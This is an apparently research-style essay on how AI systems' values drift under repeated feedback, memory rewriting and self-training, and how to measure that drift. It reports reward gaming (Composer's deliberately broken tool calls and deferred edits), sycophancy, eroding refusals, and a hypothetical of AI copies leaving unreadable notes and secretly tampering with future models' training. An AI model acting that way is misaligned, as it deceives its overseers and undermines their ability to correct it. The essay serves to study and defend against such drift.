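Here p² is the share of questions for which both answers flatter, and 2p(1 − p) is the share for which only one does. One round raises p from 50% to 52.5%. The second round starts from a model that flatters more, so the chosen answers contain still more flattery. The table shows the final value of p if the company collects 1.8 million choices in total over different numbers of rounds.

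| Rounds | Choices per round | Flattering answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800,000 | 52.5% |
| 6 | 300,000 | 64.7% |
| 30 | 60,000 | 95.6% |
| 180 | 10,000 | practically 100% |

A single round ends at 52.5% no matter how many choices it contains, because every choice is between answers from the starting model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this result for fixed preferences, in which the average reward rises from round to round and its variance collapses.

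Small daily updates would change p more slowly than the table suggests, because each moves the model only part of the way toward the chosen answers. If each of 180 updates covers a thirtieth of the distance, p ends at 64.6%, almost the same as after six full rounds. A compressed run can therefore reproduce this drift if it collects fresh choices from each new version of the model. If it collects all six batches from the starting model instead, p cannot pass 52.5%, however long the training lasts.

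Mixing in fixed data weakens the loop. If a fifth of each round's data comes from a reference set in which half the answers are flattering, p levels off at about 60%.

### Reward for doing the job well

After release, an agent learns from whatever its job rewards, and nobody has chosen its tasks with the aim of protecting its values. When the agent tries something that earns more reward, the next update makes it try that more often. Composer's habit of putting off risky edits is an example. Training on old logs cannot reproduce this feedback, because the logs contain only what an earlier version happened to try. A laboratory needs to run many rounds of acting and updating, so that the model has a chance to find the rewarded behaviour. It has to wait in real time only when results arrive slowly, as when a sales agent's reward depends on whether customers renew their contracts a year later.

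*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of a customer-service agent's work. The agent's weights stayed fixed, and it learned by looking up records of past cases and the feedback on them. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

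Whether such an incident comes early or late is partly luck. If it has a 2% chance of happening in each round, a run of six rounds will contain at least one about 11% of the time, and a run of 180 rounds about 97% of the time. Thirty separate runs of six rounds, which could be done in parallel, would have the same 97% chance of containing at least one. But short runs can replace a long one in this way only if the chance in each round does not depend on what happened before. An agent that starts granting unreasonable refunds after a hundred angry customers would never do so in a short run.

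Avoiding penalties can have the same effect as earning rewards. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) let a mathematics agent choose between using a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7 points, and reasoning unaided, for a penalty of 0.2. The agent first worked on easy problems that it could usually solve without the tool. It then used the tool less on hard problems too. In a model rewarded for tool use during training, the rate of tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2% over five rounds, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Here too the weights stayed fixed, and only the history in the prompt changed.

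### Training on its own answers

Some training loops need no users. The model writes answers, a program selects or improves some of them, and the next update trains the model on those answers.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects models that already have a fault. This kind of training teaches a model to agree with itself across several samples or differently worded prompts, without giving it the correct answer. The study used 108 models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, that the researchers had deliberately given a fault. Some exploited loopholes in their tasks to earn reward, some had emergent misalignment, some relied on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, and some were sycophantic, confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The researchers applied seven methods of consistency training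 in 602 runs and compared each fault before and after. Because the size of the effect varied greatly, they mainly counted how often the fault shrank.

| Fault | Runs in which it shrank |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Misleading cues | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

If the training had no effect, about half the runs would show a decrease. One method trains the model to respond internally to a leading question as it does to a neutral one. It lowered reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 19 points.

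Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same when the prompt or the sampling changes. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways. Selection also seems to matter. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points when the researchers trained models on a single unselected answer to each prompt, but rose by 4.2 points when they kept the answer that the model was most confident in. The flattery example also depends on selection, since p stays at 50% if users have no preference.

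Sycophancy grew by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama but hardly changed in the instruction-trained versions, which are closer to a released assistant. Each run included only one pass of labelling and training, so these changes do not require many rounds or elapsed time. But the runs do not show whether sycophancy would keep growing with repeated passes.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave Qwen and Llama models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on answers from the one before. When each round started again from the original model and trained it to imitate the latest answers, the trait usually persisted or faded. With enough data, a mystical tone stayed level for 20 rounds. Growth was rare and fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with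 24 examples, but faded when just two more were added.

With DPO, by contrast, traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers often remained coherent. In each round, the researchers trained the model to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model, and they kept the updated weights for the next round. When every round started from the original weights instead, most of the growth disappeared. A laboratory that restarts from the released model each time could therefore miss drift that a company would cause by repeatedly updating the same weights.

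The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop, though, because a model that keeps its weights for five rounds has also had about five times as much training as one that starts again each round. Training another model for just as long on the first round's pairs would show how much of the growth came from fresh data. Roe and colleagues also built the preference for recent answers into the experiment instead of observing it in users.

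Shao and colleagues studied self-training over more steps, using Qwen models with 7 billion parameters that generated their own coding tasks and learned from solving them. They trained the models for 200 steps and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the data the models generated contained nothing openly harmful. This kind of gradual decline takes many rounds of training, but the rounds can run as fast as the computers allow.

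### Users who adapt to the system

In the flattery example, users' preferences never change, but real users may come to like what they are used to. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions. In the paper's mathematical model, users' preferences move part of the way toward the system's average output after each round.

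Suppose users start with no preference and the assistant can give only two kinds of answer, flattering or not. Under the equations, an assistant that starts by flattering in 51% of its answers eventually flatters in all of them, while one that starts at 49% eventually never flatters. For larger numbers of options, Wei and colleagues prove that an option wins if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the assistant's output and users' preferences. A laboratory whose starting model differed from the deployed one by two percentage points could therefore predict drift in the wrong direction. If enough reference data is mixed in, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point.

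This mechanism needs many rounds and, with real people, enough time for them to change. Users have little time to change between versions in Composer's cycle of about five hours, but they have months between quarterly releases. A laboratory can simulate the users, but it has to choose how quickly their tastes change, and that rate can only come from observations of people.

### Rewriting memories

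An agent can go through similar loops without any change to its weights, by writing notes and reading them later. The resulting changes in behaviour are not value drift in the strict sense, but they provide evidence about the effect of repeated rounds, because researchers can keep the material the same and vary how often the agent rewrites it.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without help. The model still solved every puzzle after turning all 19 solutions into written lessons at once, but when it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its score fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, although the solutions were the same. In ten repeats with 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

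The model sometimes grouped unrelated puzzles or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and its later rewrites built on these mistakes. A laboratory that pooled the same material into one large update would have reported no damage.

Long conversations cause the same problem when an agent keeps summarizing them to save space. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a week-long, 350-turn history that has been summarized at least three times. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that errors in rewritten memories accumulate, whereas an error in looking up an unchanged document affects only one step. A note that a user "often likes short answers" could become "likes short answers" and later "wants only short answers". This drift depends on the number of rewrites, and a laboratory can produce three summaries in minutes.

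An agent's own notes can also weaken its refusals. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent extract strategies from its programming work over three rounds. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

### Reflection that reorganizes values

Notes can also record conclusions about what to value. Richard Ngo uses the term value systematization for the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. A person who starts with rules against lying, stealing and cruelty might decide that they all serve to reduce suffering, and then judge each rule by that aim. Similarly, an assistant whose instructions conflict could look for a principle that covers both. It could save that principle in a memory file, or later training could write it into the weights. In new cases, the principle may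 lead to answers that the original instructions would have ruled out.

A single conclusion could be enough to cause such a change if the system keeps it, so the change does not require many rounds or a long time. Researchers disagree about how likely agents are to reflect in this way. An agent can ask how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. But planning also involves dropping subgoals that are not worth pursuing, and an agent practised at that might also ask whether its instructions are worth following.

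The case for value systematization in AI agents is mostly theoretical so far. A compressed run on conversations recorded from an earlier version of the model would be a poor test of it, because the model would not draw its own conclusions. A laboratory would learn more by giving the model conflicting instructions and letting it keep the principles it arrives at.

### Spread through shared memory

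If many copies of an assistant share a memory, one copy's conclusion can reach all the others. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen gives the example of an AI system that occasionally dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. One copy leaves a note about this for later copies, in a form that people cannot read. Over time, the concern could become strong enough to motivate copies to secretly tamper with the training of future models. Values that favour long-term influence have an advantage in spreading, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on.

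A rare note takes many rounds of writing and reading to spread, though not necessarily much time. A test also needs enough conversations for such a note to appear at all. If one conversation in 100,000 produces one, a test with 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of containing it.

Han and colleagues observed a simple case of behaviour spreading among eight copies of a Qwen model. Colluding earned a copy a higher reward only if enough others also colluded, and all copies saw everyone's earlier choices and rewards. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion reduced the rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but it rose again over the three rounds. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged collusion. The same model can therefore drift in opposite directions depending on whether its first few attempts succeed.

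Mallen calls the risk speculative because nobody has seen a clear example. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of his post adds that selection among text memories is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, and thinks that if training has not made a model seek power, its memories are very unlikely to do so later. This argument is weaker if developers worked hard to prevent power-seeking during training but did nothing to prevent it afterwards. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) is more pessimistic about completely isolated groups of agents, and argues that they cannot both keep evolving and stay as safe as they were.

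### Corrections that miss hidden changes

Developers will try to correct the drift they notice, and this creates another feedback loop. Over many rounds, the corrections could leave mostly drift that the tests miss, as the Alignment Drift Hypothesis predicts. The effect requires many corrections, but elapsed time matters only if problems take weeks to detect.

After just one round in Africa and Mani's experiment, reward hacking and emergent misalignment had often shrunk. But harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, a separate test of refusals, had risen in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who tested only for the original fault would have counted many of these runs as improvements.

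Corrections can also be incomplete. Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models brief safety training, which raised its share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the starting level. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. A compressed run should therefore include the company's corrections, and its final tests should cover more than the company's own tests.

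### Growing a history instead of writing one

Mallen doubts that tests before release can reliably catch drift through memory. The notes in a real memory bank have survived repeated selection, and each could influence what later copies wrote. Developers could write a synthetic bank as large as the one a system will have after months of use, but its notes would not have gone through this process. It may therefore lack the notes that would have survived because they were good at spreading.

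One reply is that a laboratory can let the memory build up from the model's own activity instead of writing it directly. Copies of the model can work for simulated users in simulated environments while the laboratory stores the results or trains on them, then repeats the process. Shao and colleagues ran 100 rounds of customer service without real customers and 200 steps of self-training without any users. A laboratory can therefore compress feedback into less time if each round still builds on the results of earlier ones.

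A laboratory can simulate all 180 rounds in an afternoon or merge them into six. Simulating every round quickly changes only the speed, which matters mainly where people adapt or results arrive slowly. Merging rounds also assumes that the system's behaviour changes little within each merged round. The laboratory can test this assumption by doubling the number of merged rounds and halving the effect of each. In the flattery example, twelve half-sized rounds end at 64.6%, compared with 64.7% for six full ones, so merging barely changes the result. The memory experiment by Zhang and colleagues would probably fail a similar test, because the score depended heavily on how the updates divided the material.

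Mallen points out that some failures may appear only after many changes, in a deployment much larger than a testing budget can reproduce. A deployment with a million conversations a day has 180 million in 180 days, and a laboratory that can afford to run only 1% of that number will miss many rare events and most of their consequences.

The simulated users also have to react like real ones, because any error in their reactions carries into the next round. If they choose flattery 52% of the time when real users would choose it 55% of the time, the rate in the flattery example reaches 51% after one round instead of 52.5%. Few experiments would detect that difference, but after thirty rounds the rate reaches 77% instead of 96%.

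## Measuring slow drift and checking compressed runs against deployed systems

A short formula gives the number of answers an experiment needs to detect a small change in behaviour. Suppose a researcher collects n answers from a model before an update and n after it, and counts the bad ones. Let p be the average of the two rates of bad answers. Chance alone gives the measured difference between the rates a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting both directions, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). The first requirement takes 1.96 standard errors and the second another 0.84, so the true change, d, must be at least 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

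n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where 16 is 2 × 2.8², rounded up.

Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 145 answers from each version, while detecting a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% takes about 770,000. The second rise is a hundredth as large, which alone would require 10,000 times as many answers, but the lower average rate nearly halves that number.

The formula assumes that answers are independent and that the judge makes no mistakes. Answers to six wordings of the same question are not independent. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan found that the similarity between such paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of answers needed from 770,000 to 2.3 million. One of his AI judges flagged only 77% of harmful medical answers, although it never flagged a correct answer as harmful. With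 that judge, a true rise of 0.1 points would be measured as 0.077 points, and detecting it would take about a million independent answers.

Many small tests can reveal a trend that none of them could detect alone. If the rate rises steadily from 5% to 15% over 180 days, testing only the first and last versions takes 288 answers in total. Fitting a line through daily tests takes 864 answers, or about five a day, for the same chance of detecting the rise. It takes three times as many because tests near the middle of the period contribute little to the estimate of the slope. The line could also miss a temporary change. Testing each daily update separately would produce about nine false alarms in 180 days even if the model never changed.

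### Checking the instrument first

Few studies of drift report how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan checks a set of test questions as one would check a measuring instrument. He used two small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, which answers immediately, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning first. Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down resources or access that its task does not require. Thirty more tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests tested whether it refuses.

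In the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan produced known doses of drift by varying the share of harmful answers in the medical advice used for fine-tuning. Each dose used the same 6,000 questions. His baseline was a model trained only on correct answers to them, because fine-tuning changes a model even when the data are harmless. Correct advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with its reasoning switched off. A laboratory that compared its compressed run only with the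 original model could easily blame users' feedback for a change that any fine-tuning would have caused.

Kaplan also compared two models' answers to each question, so that differences in difficulty cancelled out. He calculated the margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. With 30 questions, the test could detect a shift of about 3 points in Qwen when it reasoned, and 6.5 to 11 points in the models whose answers varied more. The judge caused only 2% to 16% of the noise, so more questions would improve the test far more than a better judge would.

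When Kaplan found no significant change, he calculated how large a change the test could have missed. In one comparison, any drift was probably smaller than 2.9 points. In another, it could have been as large as 9.2 points. An ordinary report would describe both results as "no significant drift". Kaplan did not decide in advance how large a difference he would treat as negligible, but researchers testing compression should do so.

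A combined score can hide drift even when the test is precise. In a preliminary run across seven traits, harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest worsened by about 18 points.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's most surprising result involves a setting that operators often change to save time or money. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often the models gave the aligned answer on self-interest than the baseline trained on correct advice did.

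| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until 90% of its training data were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights drifted steadily further as the harmful share rose. In another experiment with 75% harmful data, allowing only 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four fifths of the drift, even though the reasoning was often cut off before the model had finished.

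One possible explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so training mainly changed the answers the model gives without reasoning. Reasoning may also bring back behavior from the original safety training. Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning toward a harmful aim and then hiding it, since misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies.

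A compressed run and a deployment must therefore be measured in the same settings. If a laboratory tested its model with reasoning on and an auditor tested the deployed model with reasoning off, identical weights could appear to differ by 30 points. The reasoning length limit must also match. Ideally the server should too, because readings of the unmodified Qwen varied between servers by up to about 3 points, which is as large as the smallest drift the test could detect.

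The result also suggests how slow drift could seem sudden. A model's weights might change steadily for months before tests with reasoning on detected any effect. But each row of the table describes a separately trained model, so the jump at 90% is between doses, and nobody has shown that it would occur over time in one model.

Measuring a model's internal activity would avoid some of this trouble. When 75% of Qwen's training data was harmful, an internal reading associated with power-seeking had already moved 71% of the way to its full shift, although the answers Qwen gave after reasoning had hardly changed. But the reading was not specific to harm, since training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful content added afterward did. An auditor who relied on such readings would need to compare them against the same harmless baseline.

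### A direct test of compression

With a reliable measurement of drift, a laboratory could test compression directly on the 180 days of conversations in the running example. It would train copies of the deployed model on the same data, in the same order, at compression factors of 1, 3, 10 and 30, so the runs would take 180, 60, 18 and 6 updates. The run with 180 updates is the slow reference. It would not have to take 180 days, because the conversations are already on record.

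For each factor, the laboratory would keep the data the same and look for a learning rate at which the model ends with the same performance on users' tasks as the slow reference. It would then measure refusals, honesty and flattery every 30 days up to day 180. All four runs finish an update on each of these days, so the laboratory can compare how drift develops as well as the final scores.

The test needs two versions of the data. One should contain feedback known to shift values, because if no model drifts, the results will match at every compression factor and the experiment will show very little. The other should be a harmless control. If refusals fall further at high compression even in the control, the cause is the larger steps, not the content of the feedback.

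The laboratory should also decide before the first run how close a match has to be. Suppose it requires refusal rates within 3 percentage points of the slow reference. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must then lie between −3 and +3 points. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough, because a small, noisy experiment could miss even a large one. If the models comply with about 10% of harmful requests and the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing this test requires roughly 1,700 independent answers per model.

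Collecting more answers does not reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose the final refusal rates of repeated runs at the same compression factor have a standard deviation of 2 points. With five random seeds per factor, the confidence interval extends about 2.4 points on either side of the measured difference, even with unlimited test questions. The comparison would succeed only if the two averages were within about 0.6 points of each other. With twenty seeds, the interval shrinks to about 1.1 points on either side, so the comparison could succeed with a much larger difference between the averages.

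Existing studies have done parts of this test. Marek and colleagues compared learning rates at matched learning, but measured how well models remembered English. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) used matched training schedules and saved checkpoints to separate where a model ends up from how it gets there, but it also measured abilities. It warns that preserving an ability does not establish that a model is safe, since the same protection can preserve undesirable behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared how schedules affect alignment at similar training loss, but over a narrow range of learning rates. Kaplan included the null test, the known doses, some repeated seeds and the bounds, but kept the learning rate fixed.

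No published study seems to have combined these parts to test whether compression preserves changes in values. Even a successful test would show only that a few large updates can replace many small ones on recorded data. The test would leave out users' reactions to the model as it drifts, so the laboratory would still have to compare the results with a real deployment.

### Repeated tests of ChatGPT

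Most public records of deployed systems describe changes between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions, which could explain several of the changes.

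These differences are much larger than ordinary variation. According to Kaplan, the same study found that versions disagreed with themselves only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. But two measurements three months apart do not show what happened between them. The 33-point drop on prime numbers could have come from one replacement or from 90 daily changes of less than 0.4 points each.

*ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT more often and found that its scores changed in steps. Its score on questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. Its score for recognising emotions rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then dropped to 25.1% in September. The biggest changes came between March and April and between June and July, with a stable period in between, so the researchers inferred that OpenAI had released new versions. A single replacement of the model is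 the more natural explanation for each step, but thirty small updates within one month would look the same in monthly tests.

Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's API. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. OpenAI can point that name to a new version at any time, so Kirgis and colleagues could measure the change but could not tell how many updates had produced it.

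### A bad update and a spreading habit

Developers know far more about their updates than outsiders do, and OpenAI has published two unusually detailed accounts. In April 2025 it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this was one of a series of updates to the model, including five major ones focused on personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, researchers test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them in one new model.

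The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing the changes separately and adding up their effects would not have revealed the problem.

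OpenAI's own tests also missed the sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. The standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new model, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. An outsider would have seen three changes in behaviour within a week, only two of them caused by a change in weights. Tests run in mid-April and mid-May would have missed the whole episode.

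This was a large replacement that combined many small changes to a training recipe, so it is poor evidence about a model that learns a little every day. But it shows that user feedback can contribute to a change in values, and that a developer can miss that change when running its usual tests.

The other account is closer to gradual accumulation, though in a habit of speech. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit grew again with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Much of it came from an optional personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. Nerdy responses were therefore nearly 80 times as likely as others to contain the word.

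OpenAI found that a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The words then spread to answers without the personality, and some of those answers became training examples for later models. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause.

Tracing the mentions of goblins to their source required OpenAI's reward scores and training data, so an outsider could only have counted them in each release. Creature words are also unusually easy to count. If the same process had made the models slightly less honest with each release, researchers would have needed thousands of judged answers to notice, and they might not have thought to look.

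### A model retrained every few hours

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours. To detect a rise in the share of bad answers from 5.0% to 5.1% before the next release, an outsider would have to collect about 43 independent answers a second.

Jackson and colleagues describe two faults in Composer that only Cursor was well placed to find. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Composer also put off risky edits, which Cursor caught by tracking the rate of edits over time. Users might have noticed the result of either fault, but they could not have told whether it had built up over many versions or arrived in one.

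Cursor publishes a chart of Composer's training score across successive versions, but has not released those versions for outside testing. It also reports that user satisfaction and the survival of edits improved between versions in live trials, but does not show how much each five-hour cycle contributed. Jackson and colleagues report that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches. Cursor therefore already pools a lot of feedback in each cycle, and a compressed run would have to pool even more.

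Cursor also replaces the model from time to time. It announced Composer 2.5 with several changes to the training methods, including written feedback aimed at particular mistakes. If Composer's honesty differed between two tests a few months apart, the cause could be hundreds of small updates, a new model, or a change in the surrounding software.

Outsiders could separate these causes if companies gave every set of weights its own identifier and kept frozen copies for testing. They could then run old and new versions side by side, on the same questions and server. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes mandatory logs of what a model has learned in deployment. With the logs and the saved versions, a laboratory could repeat the updates at different compression factors and compare the results with how the deployed model changed.

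### Evaluating trajectories

Frequent testing also has limits, because a system that learns separately for each user can develop in millions of directions. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating a system's trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change as it learns, instead of a snapshot. Evaluators would let many copies learn in simulated environments. Some copies would receive a fixed series of inputs, others would talk to simulated users who react to them, and others would choose their own next tasks. The evaluators would switch off learning at regular intervals and test each copy.

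The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how likely they are. They would also provide training data for a monitor that predicts a deployed system's future behaviour from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. A good monitor could warn a developer that a system that looks harmless is likely to behave badly later. It would also have to report how uncertain its forecast was.

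Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that both parts of the plan could fail. The forecasts require small differences between systems to stay small, but in some systems, such as the weather, these differences grow exponentially. If two copies of an assistant differ by 0.01 percentage points in some trait, and the difference doubles every ten days, they will differ by about 10 points after 100 days. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 33 days.

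A compressed run would not follow the course of such a deployment, and neither would a second slow run from almost the same start. In the test of compression described above, this would appear as large differences between slow runs with different seeds. The laboratory would then have to check whether compressed and slow runs end with the same spread of outcomes, which takes many more runs than comparing two averages.

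A system can also have several attractors, which are end states that nearby trajectories move toward. If half the slow runs end with a refusal rate of 98% and half with 70%, a compressed run that ends at 84% would match their average but not the result of any individual run.

Rare end states are easy to miss. If 5% of deployments end badly, there is a 36% chance that none of twenty independent runs will, and it takes 59 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Large steps could also move a model from near one end state to near another, so compressed runs might reach the same end states as real deployments but at different rates.

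Whether real AI systems behave like this is an open question. A single pair of runs that drift apart is enough to demonstrate sensitivity, but runs that stay together cannot rule it out under untested conditions. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to start with today's systems, and developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. For example, developers could use an update rule that pulls similar systems back together, or reset a system's accumulated experience before forecasts become unreliable. With resets, a laboratory would have to reproduce only the period between them.
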